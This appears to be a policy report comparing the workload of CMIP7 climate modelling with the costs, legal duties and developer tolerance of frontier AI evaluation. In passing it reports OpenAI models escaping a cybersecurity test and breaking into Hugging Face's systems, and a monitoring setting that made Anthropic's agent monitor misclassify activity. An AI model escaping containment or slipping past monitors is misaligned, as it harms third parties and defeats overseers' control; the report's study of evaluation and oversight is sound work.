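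Submitting the form also took longer than it needed to. In December 2025 CMIP sent out a spreadsheet so that several experts at a centre could fill in their parts, but most centres had to enter the same information again in online forms. In February 2026 CMIP advised them to do this two to three weeks before writing their final files. By May it advised starting about a month before preparing data for publication. CMIP was short of reviewers, so it asked the people submitting forms to spend about half an hour a week reviewing other centres' forms. A common deadline makes such shortages worse, because all the centres need the same few reviewers in the same months.

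Centres also have to register their institution, rearrange the internal structure of their files and pass automatic format checks. CMIP may remove data that fail the most important checks. In April 2025 its infrastructure panel said the technical changes then planned would not be onerous. The checks should prevent some of the errors that centres had to correct after publication in CMIP6. But they take time just before publication, when a centre that received its forcings late has the least to spare.

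### Proposals for routine production

Some scientists want to take the routine simulations out of the research project. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Coordinating climate modeling to stimulate climate science* summarises a 2024 argument by Stevens, one of its directors, that CMIP has grown to use an estimated $3 billion of research facilities for what is nearly an operational service. Stevens thinks this serves society badly and stifles research. He proposes a separate organisation to produce climate projections routinely, so that CMIP no longer has to follow the IPCC's timetable.

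The $3 billion must cover far more than running the CMIP6 simulations. At the rough prices used earlier, CNRM-CERFACS spent about €11 million on computing and staff. If all 48 institutions in CMIP6 had spent that much, the total would be just over €500 million. The $3 billion may include model development, the data network or several phases of CMIP.

*The need to operationalize climate modelling* (Jakob, Gettelman and Pitman, 2023) also called for this kind of change. Dunne and colleagues cite both papers for the view that using climate models more continuously might serve assessments and climate services better. The case for the change is that researchers need the freedom to alter models and experiments, while a city planning its flood defences needs consistent data on a predictable date.

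Hewitt and colleagues propose a timetable for this. Centres would extend the historical simulation every year and produce new projections every five years, in step with the Global Stocktake, the regular review of progress under the Paris Agreement. A centre could use its existing model if its next one was not ready, and could run the projections at any point in the five years. This flexibility would address much of the problem with a common deadline. The specialist MIPs would remain research projects, while the regular simulations would move in stages to a partly operational service.

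The first stage would be annual forcings, which Naik and colleagues argued for in a *Nature* comment, *Climate models need more frequent releases of input data* (2025). According to CMIP's summary, they want a release every year instead of every five to seven years. The historical forcings for CMIP6 ended in 2014, so they were almost 11 years out of date when the full CMIP7 set was ready.

Annual releases are compatible with the request for frozen inputs if each release adds a year and leaves the earlier values unchanged. The 2024 survey recorded questions about what annual releases would mean for centres. Extending EC-Earth3's historical simulation by one year takes about two and a half hours and €24 of computing. Staff time would be a bigger burden, because someone would have to install the new forcings and then format, check and publish the output every year. If a release also corrected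 earlier decades, a centre might have to repeat most of the simulation.

Dunne and colleagues reply that no modelling centre, country or international body yet has the capabilities and infrastructure for sustained production. O'Rourke's requirements include dedicated staff and resources that are "not in kind" (centres would not have to lend them), suitable governance, and a change from research timelines to operational delivery. Hewitt and colleagues, several of whom help run CMIP, agree that a routine service needs sustained funding. They seem to disagree with Stevens more about how soon the split can happen than about whether it should.

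Operational forcings are the most realistic place to start. O'Rourke reports that the Copernicus Climate Change Service planned to invite bids in April 2026 to support a regular supply of historical forcings. A regular supply would address the most common complaint about CMIP6 without requiring any centre to set up its own production service.

### CMIP7 in late 2026

The table compares the dates that CMIP announced during 2025 and 2026 with what happened.

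| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Full set of historical forcings | End of August 2025 | 29 October 2025, with new ozone data in February 2026 |
| Forcings for the first two scenarios | January 2026 | 14 April 2026 |
| Publishing system open for CMIP7 data | End of 2025, then 11 May 2026, then 1 June | By 4 June 2026 |
| First two scenarios from about 14 centres | 1 July 2026 | Unclear |
| Fast Track data | End of 2026 | Under way |

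Groups that study regional climate, ice sheets and the impacts of climate change need the first two scenarios (highest and very low emissions) early because they have to run their own models before the IPCC's deadline. The input4MIPs *2026-02-12 update* (2026) reports that about 14 centres intended to supply these scenarios, along with the control and historical simulations, by 1 July. In the 2024 survey, a respondent warned that scenario forcings in early 2026 might come too late for results by mid-year.

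The 11 weeks between 14 April and 1 July were still long enough to run the two scenarios, which total 158 simulated years and take 16 days with EC-Earth3 and 44 with UKESM1. But a centre could keep to this schedule only if it had already repeated its historical simulation with the new ozone data, or did not need to. Once the system opened, it had less than four weeks to publish the results. In April the impacts project ISIMIP wrote to the centres that it had "not yet given up the hope" of contributing to the IPCC report, and asked for any finished control and historical simulations so that it could start preparing.

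Most of the projections were probably late. On 1 September, Hausfather wrote in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026) that modelling groups were "just getting started" on the full simulations. Some results were available by mid-November. EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026) describes a seminar on data that centres had submitted to the publishing system or were about to submit, including output from a high-resolution Met Office model. It is unclear how many centres had published which experiments by then. In May, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues wrote in *Guest post* (2026) that they expected more than 30 centres to take part in CMIP7.

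The centres have less time than they had in CMIP6. CLIVAR, an international programme on the ocean and climate, is planning a workshop in January 2027 to help researchers analyse the new simulations and publish before an IPCC deadline of 15 March. The deadline falls about 16 months after the full set of historical forcings became available and 13 months after the ozone correction, compared with 26 months after the last release in CMIP6. Governments had not agreed on the timetable for IPCC reports when Dingley and colleagues wrote in May, so the deadline may still move.

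No centre is known to have cut its contribution because of the workload, but the American contribution is in doubt for other reasons. In March, *Trump cuts threaten US role in global climate modeling* (Harvey, 2026) reported on the four American groups that usually take part. NOAA's laboratory planned to continue, although it had lost experts who would have helped with the simulations. NASA confirmed that its scientists would be represented, but the White House was withholding funds for its science missions. NCAR was operating as normal while the administration planned to dismantle it. It was unclear whether the Department of Energy would run simulations or continue to host CMIP data. If American groups do less, the fall in CMIP's total output will be weak evidence that the new design has eased the load on a typical centre.

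The British contribution shows how a short list of experiments can still produce a lot of work. UKESM's *Using Model Outputs* lists three models for the Fast Track, and each needs its own core simulations. One of them, UKESM1.3, is an improved version of the Earth system model used in CMIP6. Its successor, UKESM2, was not due until mid-2026, and the developers hope to repeat the DECK and some of the projections with the new model later. With a more flexible timetable, they might have needed to run those experiments only once.

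Dingley and colleagues expect CMIP7 to produce more than 5 petabytes of data, about a third of the CMIP6 archive. This is the clearest sign of a lighter load, but the forecast covers fewer centres, and the CMIP6 archive kept growing for years after its first deadline, so it is too early to say whether the total load has fallen. It has probably fallen for large centres that ran most of the CMIP6 experiments and now stop at the Fast Track. For a small centre that only ran the required experiments, the computing is about the same as before, and the extra registration and checks have probably made taking part more work.

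## What evaluation already costs frontier AI developers

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models already test them before release, partly for their own purposes and partly because governments ask them to. Like a climate centre, a developer needs computing, staff and time for this. Testing can also expose confidential information about an unreleased product, a concern that climate centres mostly don't have.

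A rough formula covers the costs that can be put in money:

cost = (tasks × attempts × price per attempt) + (staff days × cost per day) + (days of delay × cost of a day's delay)

A task is one problem for the model, such as repairing a faulty program. Evaluators often give a model several attempts at each task, because it may succeed once and fail the next time. An evaluation with 400 tasks and three attempts at each would take 1,200 attempts. The computing would cost $6,000 at $5 an attempt and $240,000 at $200.

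### Computing

Both prices are realistic for AI agents, models that work through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 77 long tasks, with a three-hour limit per task. The average cost per task ranged from $3.71 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to $397.16 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, the 1,200 attempts in the illustration would cost about $4,500 or $477,000.

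These figures are estimates from list prices, without the discounts that companies often give for repeated input. A developer testing its own model pays for the computing but not for any profit margin in the list price, so its cost is probably lower than these estimates. But it can't save money by switching to a cheaper model, because it has to test the one it is about to release.

Older figures are much lower. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a public comparison of agents, ran nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) for about $40,000, or less than $2 for each of 21,730 attempts. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) later put the leaderboard's costs at about $46,000 for 242 runs, an average of $190 to run one agent through one benchmark. Both totals come from the same leaderboard, which had added runs in the meantime, although Hugging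 Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calls the second an independent reproduction.

Costs differ greatly between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. The last row of the table comes from Li and colleagues, and the others come from Hugging Face. Each range runs from the cheapest to the most expensive agent.

| Benchmark | One run covers | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
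| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19–$77 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5–$1,610 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | $4–$1,600 |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replication of 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 77 tasks of up to three hours | $285–$30,581 |

Spending more does not always produce a better result. Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 to test one combination of model and supporting software on Online Mind2Web and $171 to test another, but the two combinations differed in accuracy by only two percentage points.

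High prices also leave gaps in the results. Kapoor and colleagues left Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected the run to cost about $20,000. The leaderboard has since grown to 54 models, but only nine appear on every benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes the many missing combinations of model and benchmark to the expense. The gaps resemble those in CMIP6, where researchers often could not find the same output from enough models.

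Repetition multiplies these costs. On one customer-service benchmark, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed consistently across eight runs. Running everything in the original leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, according to Hugging Face. Developers may also test a model repeatedly while building it. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through the software benchmark SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three frontier models, and that a development cycle can involve dozens of such runs.

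Stopping each attempt sooner would save money, but it can change how models rank. An agent rereads its growing history at every step, so long attempts become steadily more expensive. In the three-hour runs by Li and colleagues, the first hour accounted for 18% of the spending and 58% of the solved tasks, and the last hour for 51% and 21%. A one-hour limit would have saved most of the money, but it would have moved Hunyuan hy4 from fourth place to ninth because that model works slowly.

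For a safety evaluation, the missed successes matter more than the ranking. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, measured how a model's success depends on the number of tokens it can use. Tokens are the word fragments by which companies measure and charge for use. *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. When the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, the best models went from reliably completing tasks that take an expert about two hours to completing tasks that take 14. A developer that used the lower limit could seriously underestimate what its model can do.

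Harder tasks will therefore make evaluation more expensive. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra used about 39 million tokens per task, and the cost worked out to $10 per million tokens. At that rate, an attempt that uses 100 million tokens costs about $1,000, and 1,200 such attempts cost $1.2 million. Evaluators can reach similar conclusions with fewer tasks, but this saves less on tests of agents than on simple question-and-answer tests.

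Even $1.2 million is small compared with the $50 million to $100 million that Hugging Face gives as the cost of training a frontier model. The cost of computing is a much bigger obstacle for outsiders. Running PaperBench three times on each of six models, as a researcher might for a published comparison, costs more than $150,000.

### Staff and expert time

Evaluations need engineers to set them up and people to check the results. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week, and their shared software cut this to hours. They also had to discard results they had paid for, because they found that an agent from the benchmark's official code contained examples from the test. In eight other cases, agents had found the correct answers online. An AI system can search the records for such problems, but a person still has to confirm them and decide which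 results to keep.

Some evaluations need a human baseline, which measures how people perform on the same tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the non-profit evaluator METR used people with professional experience in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They worked with their screens and audio recorded to prevent cheating, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for working fast. METR kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460, excluding failures, irrelevant tasks and attempts with problems such as forbidden use of AI.

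Another METR benchmark includes 71 expert attempts, each limited to eight hours, or up to 568 hours of work. At a guessed rate of $100 an hour, they would cost up to about $57,000. The same baseline can be reused for every new model until the tasks become too easy, so several developers could share the expense.

Prices are much harder to find for expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help or behaviour out of a model, and for laboratory trials that compare people working with and without AI. These methods are probably among the most expensive, because they take hours of each participant's time, which a developer can't replace with more computing. Qualified people are also scarce. The EU's guidelines for evaluation teams suggest a doctorate or equivalent experience in the relevant field, or three years of work in it.

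Suppose five people spend 20 working days on the 400 tasks, at $1,500 a day each. Their time costs $150,000, which is 25 times the computing cost at $5 an attempt but less than the computing cost at $200 an attempt.

### Present duties

Three sets of rules already shape how frontier developers evaluate their models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text of that chapter and a statement by its drafters, who assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

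The California law SB 53 applies from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, shows that most duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The US framework is voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave federal agencies 60 days to design it. The order concerns models with advanced cyber capabilities and does not authorise any licensing requirement.

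| | EU Code | California's SB 53 | US framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write it, assess it at least yearly, send it to the EU's AI Office | Write, publish and follow it, review it yearly | – |
| Tests before release | Four named risks and any others the developer identifies | Those in the developer's own framework | Classified cyber tests |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Disclose how far they were involved | Federal agencies |
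| Report at release | Full report to the AI Office | Public summary | – |
| Early access for government | – | – | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
| Regular updates | Every six months for the most capable models | Every three months on risks from internal use | – |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | – |

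The EU Code requires the most testing. It names four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer must describe how harm could come about, test the model, and estimate the harm's probability and severity. It must also test whether its safeguards hold up against attempts to get around them. Evaluators have to bring out the model's abilities at least as well as a likely attacker could, so a quick run with default settings is not enough.

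The developer then writes a Model Report with all the relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. After release, it has to monitor how people use the model and give outside evaluators free access. It also runs lighter tests at chosen points throughout the model's life, including during training.

SB 53 mostly requires developers to write documents. It prescribes no particular test, but a developer has to follow the framework it has published, so testing that it promised voluntarily becomes a legal duty. The report required at release can be part of a system card, the document in which many developers already describe a new model's abilities and risks, so it adds little work for a developer that already publishes a thorough one.

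The number of evaluations in a system card is a poor measure of the load on developers, because one entry might be a public benchmark that costs $13 to run and another a study with dozens of experts. SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments and their results, but it does not require a common format that would make such counts comparable.

Under the US framework, a developer can ask the government to determine whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", can give agencies access to the model, and can help choose the partners that get access next. The government runs the tests, so the developer's work is probably mainly arranging secure access and answering questions.

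### Time before release

The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. This has to cover designing or adapting tests, fixing errors, running the tests and analysing the results. Computing takes little of this time when a developer can run hundreds of attempts in parallel, so most of it is for people's work. A new or unusual method may need longer.

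The US period of up to 30 days comes before a developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which may be some time before the public release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note, advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for it. If the government and the outside evaluators work at the same time, both can finish in 30 days. If the government starts after the evaluators finish, the two periods take 58 days.

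It is hard to establish how much time outside evaluators had before recent releases, partly because of the reporting rules. California requires developers to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but not the number of days they had. The EU requires developers to describe the access and other resources evaluators received, but in a report to the AI Office. The public gets a shorter version, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

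An evaluation delays a release only while the release is waiting for it, so a long evaluation causes little delay if it runs while the developer is finishing the product. A bad result can add to the delay, because the Code requires a developer that finds an unacceptable risk to reduce it and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

A company at California's $500 million threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day. Suppose each day of delay costs it a tenth of that, or $137,000, and the evaluation holds up the release by five days. The full illustration is then:

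| | $5 an attempt | $200 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, 1,200 attempts | $6,000 | $240,000 |
| Staff, 100 days at $1,500 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Delay, five days at $137,000 | $685,000 | $685,000 |
| Total | $841,000 | $1,075,000 |

Making each attempt 40 times as expensive raises the total by only 28%. The result depends heavily on the assumed delay, and a developer might recover some of the lost sales later. But the largest developers earn far more than $500 million a year, and they risk a competitor releasing first. For them, releasing two days earlier could easily be worth more than all the computing costs.

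### Confidential information

The formula leaves out exposure, which is hard to price. A developer may have to show outsiders a model that its competitors don't yet know about.

The EU Code provides for evaluation teams to see a model's written reasoning and internal calculations, and to use the version with the fewest safeguards, where the evaluation needs it. That version is useful for finding dangerous abilities, but it would do the most harm if it leaked. The Model Report covers how the developer trained the model and what techniques it plans to use over the next six months. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

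SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. The White House order provides for confidentiality, intellectual property protection and measures against leaks by insiders. These protections reduce the exposure but create work that lawyers and security staff must repeat for each new evaluator.

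Evaluators also have reason to keep their tasks secret. A developer that sees the tasks could train its next model on them, and the test would then show little about the model's general ability. The Code therefore forbids developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test without the evaluator's permission. The US benchmarking process is classified, and agencies will share the assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A developer might learn that its model has crossed a threshold without learning which tasks the model solved.

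### Where the demands overlap

Cyber capability is the clearest case of repeated testing. The EU Code lists cyberattacks as a risk to assess before release, California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and the US framework begins with a cyber assessment. All three depend on how well the model can break into computer systems.

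A developer can probably use one internal evaluation for both the EU and California. The US test is classified, so it has to be separate. The Code accepts substitute evaluations for classified material, so for the EU a developer may run an unclassified imitation of what American officials are testing directly. An outside evaluator working under the Code may then test the same ability again with its own tasks.

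Some of this repetition is useful, because a developer has an interest in a reassuring result and a second team may find abilities the first missed. But four teams that each spend a week adapting similar tasks to a new model learn less than four teams that test different things.

The paperwork also overlaps. One safety framework could serve both the EU and California if it covers the EU's wider list of risks, which includes harmful manipulation. Developers need at least two versions of the release report, an unredacted one for the AI Office and a public one for California. The EU and California define incidents differently and set different reporting deadlines. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can require a report to the AI Office within five days even if nobody is hurt. In California, such a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it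 results in death or injury, and developers have 15 days to report it.

The Code and SB 53 both contain rules against duplication, but these are narrow. SB 53, in AGORA's copy, lets California accept equivalent federal rules for incident reports but not for evaluations. Under the Code, a developer can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. It can also skip outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is no more capable than one it has already assessed and is otherwise as safe. This exemption helps with minor updates but rarely with a new frontier model, which is meant to do more than the last one. Neither text has a rule that lets a developer submit another government's test in place of its own.

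Outsiders then repeat many of the public benchmarks. A Hugging Face article describes a developer paying for a set of tests, an academic group paying to reproduce part of it, an auditor paying again for the versions it cares about, and a journalist paying to check the ranking. Usually they can't build on one another's work, because the developer has published only a single accuracy figure. The article recommends publishing the full records in a common format, so that the next group can spend its money on new tests. That would work well for ordinary software tasks, but it would be much harder for tests of cyberattacks or biological weapons, where the records could help an attacker.

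## How much more evaluation developers would accept

No published survey seems to have asked AI developers how much evaluation they would accept. The closest equivalents asked different questions or interviewed mostly other people. In a July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers whether they had commissioned outside tests before release, and OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and three independent groups. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) asked interviewees what prevented them from running evaluations, but its subject was social impacts. Most of the people interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025) worked for outside evaluators, not developers.

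Developers also rarely comment directly on the workload. Anthropic has said that working with METR required "significant science and engineering support" on its side, but it has not said how much.

The other evidence is indirect. It is what developers have done and what they have asked governments for, mostly OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026. Both companies were under unusual pressure at the time. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. After such an incident, a company may accept more than it would in an ordinary year.

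### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI's statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) on the latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved its research to more isolated systems, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research".

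OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it covers. If staff can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers. The 20% is a high rate for a safeguard, but OpenAI did not say how much of its computing the monitoring covers, so the rate can't be converted into a share of the total.

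A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. GPT-6.2 Astra came out that month, so the gap in releases was fairly short.

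These events show that OpenAI will accept delay for safety reasons, but they are weaker evidence that it would accept more evaluation. The August pause was mainly to secure research systems. The shelved release is more relevant because a poor safety result changed a product's release date. But acting on a bad result from its own tests doesn't show that OpenAI would agree to run more tests for someone else. OpenAI also chose when each pause began and ended, and a protocol shared with competitors would give it less control over the timing.

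Days before OpenAI's August statement, by contrast, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down because its safeguards were good enough, and it pointed to a 186-page risk report. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that developers accept a long document more easily than a delay.

Developers would probably also accept delay more easily if their competitors faced it too. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary slowdown with rival companies, though agreement might be hard to reach. In April 2025 OpenAI had already said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A common set of tests would help, but only if all the main competitors joined.

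### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release (Apollo Research, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026). In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company, with access to its staff, documents and internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

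The scale then grew quickly. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-member METR team was getting "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with three person-weeks at Anthropic in March. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

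This is the best evidence that developers would accept more outside scrutiny. It was not entirely spontaneous, since companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But the accord did not require Anthropic to give anyone a desk and company equipment.

The terms of access are less generous than the numbers. Altman promised evaluators employee-like access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that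 assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge, which seems right. It was easy to promise access in general terms, and the limits appeared once the company had to agree on the details.

OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict what evaluators can publish. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

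Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

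For an earlier review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions. That review contains no specific redactions requested by Anthropic. The subject partly explains the difference, because competitors are especially interested in how a company speeds up its research. But evaluators with deeper access will also see more material they can't publish.

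Developers therefore seem much more willing to show secrets to a few trusted outsiders than to let competitors learn them. Still, competitors have accepted some shared tests. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all took part in a study by METR, an outside evaluator, of what AI models could get away with inside the companies that built them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

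### Who pays for the outsiders

Developers might be less welcoming if they had to pay the full cost. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and let it use their models for free. Developers mostly contribute computing and staff time. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026.

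The staff time is hard to estimate. Charnock and colleagues list vetting, equipment, supervised workspaces and escorted access, which take time from engineers, lawyers, security staff and managers. Suppose each of Apollo's six evaluators needs half a day a week from someone at OpenAI. Over 17 weeks that comes to 51 working days, or about $77,000 at the $1,500 a day assumed earlier. OpenAI can easily afford this. But the people who can answer the evaluators' questions also run the training and monitoring, and the company can't quickly hire others who know its systems.

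Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a single liaison at each company to reduce this work. They expect the benefits to substantially outweigh the burden, but they advocate embedded assessments and have no figures for the hours involved.

An embedded evaluator can also shorten the delay that evaluation adds to a release, because someone who has followed a model through training can finish much of the assessment before the model is ready. In exchange, the developer shares more confidential information.

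### What developers have asked governments for

Developers' policy statements are weaker evidence than their conduct, because they can ask for a convenient rule without giving anything up. The statements do show which burdens developers want to avoid.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks for "harmonized frameworks" for transparency and accountability, and for public institutions that can test models before release. In another statement, OpenAI supports compatible international approaches to measuring what models can do, and a voluntary effort with other developers to set standards. It also backs two California bills on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors.

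"Harmonized" could mean that governments use the same definitions, or that they accept one another's test results. Accepting one another's results would save developers far more work, since a developer could run one set of cyber tests instead of the several it may now face. It is also harder to achieve, because a government that runs classified tests has reasons not to rely on anyone else's. OpenAI has already reduced duplicate paperwork with one governance framework that covers both California's law and the EU's rules.

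OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would be a heavy requirement for a company starting from nothing, but less so for OpenAI, which was already working on a framework for such documents. Because the rule would mainly burden its competitors, OpenAI's support is weak evidence that it would accept much more work itself, though it would also have to stop a training run if its own documents were not ready.

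In April 2025 the company said it was improving models more often and needed evaluations that could keep up. It therefore built more automated tests, using more computing to limit the demand for experts' time, and kept expert-led "deep dives" to check that the tests measured the right things.

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. OpenAI did not disclose its five largest sources of public training data, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

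### Smaller and open-weight developers

There is much less evidence about other developers. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for embedded assessments, which is far short of a signed agreement. There is hardly any record of what small companies would accept.

An open-weight developer publishes the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can test it. METR evaluated two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 without the company's involvement, which does not show that DeepSeek would have refused to help. Such tests take none of the developer's staff time and do not delay the release. But they come too late to influence it, and the developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

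Before release, an open-weight developer faces much the same demands as other developers. It may care less about keeping the model secret, since outsiders will soon have it anyway, but it may still want to protect its data and training methods.

For a small company, staff time is probably the main obstacle. The illustration in the previous section had five people working on an evaluation for 20 days. That is a sixth of the research staff for a month at a company with 30 researchers, and half a percent at a company with 1,000. A test that would barely affect OpenAI could therefore delay a small developer's next model, even if someone else paid for the computing.

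### The two cases

One could argue that developers would tolerate much more evaluation, because even expensive evaluations cost little compared with training, and the leading developers have accepted much more in 2026 than they did in 2025. Developers also benefit from the findings. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could make the company's monitoring system misclassify the activity of the company's own agents. A company that has just seen what an escaped model can do may regard this as useful security work that someone else is paying for.

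The opposing argument is that money was never the main constraint. A developer with a fixed launch date can't recover a lost week, and it may not want to take its best engineers off the next model. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, so even a small request can mean a long wait. Charnock and colleagues add that voluntary assessments expose participating companies to legal and reputational risks that others avoid by staying out. The risk is greater for OpenAI and Anthropic now that both are preparing to go public.

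Computing capacity can also be scarce even when a company can afford more. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of capacity. A large evaluation run during such a shortage competes with paying customers for computing. But the company can schedule this single task for a quieter week, so the problem is smaller than a shortage of experts.

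The two cases are mostly about different burdens. The first is convincing on computing and on access for trusted evaluators, and the second on staff time and secrecy. They conflict only over delay. OpenAI's pauses could mean that developers will wait for safety work in general, or only when they themselves decide it is necessary. The second explanation is more likely, because OpenAI kept control of its own pauses and also tightly controlled the assessors' access, despite a public promise to treat them like employees. If a developer agreed to a fixed testing period before each release, with no right to shorten it, that would be good evidence for the first explanation.

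### A ranking of the loads

The table ranks loads, starting with the one that developers seem to bear most readily. It covers only large developers of closed models, because there is too little evidence to produce a ranking for other developers.

| Load | Main evidence | Confidence in its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computing | OpenAI absorbed a 20% overhead for monitoring, and several companies give METR free use of their models | High |
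| 2. Documents | Anthropic wrote a 186-page risk report, and OpenAI wants safety documentation to be mandatory | Fairly high |
| 3. Confidential access for a few chosen evaluators | METR works inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has signed up four assessors | Moderate, as the arrangements are new and limited |
| 4. Time of expert staff | Anthropic mentioned the support METR needed, and OpenAI automated many of its tests | Low, because nobody has published the hours |
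| 5. Delay at a time set by others | OpenAI accepted delays, but only ones it controlled | Moderate |
| 6. Publishing information that helps competitors | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative | High |

Staff time and delay could easily swap places in the table. A company between releases may have time to wait but no engineers to spare, while one about to launch may gladly assign ten more people to finish a test two days earlier. For a small developer, staff time probably belongs near the bottom.

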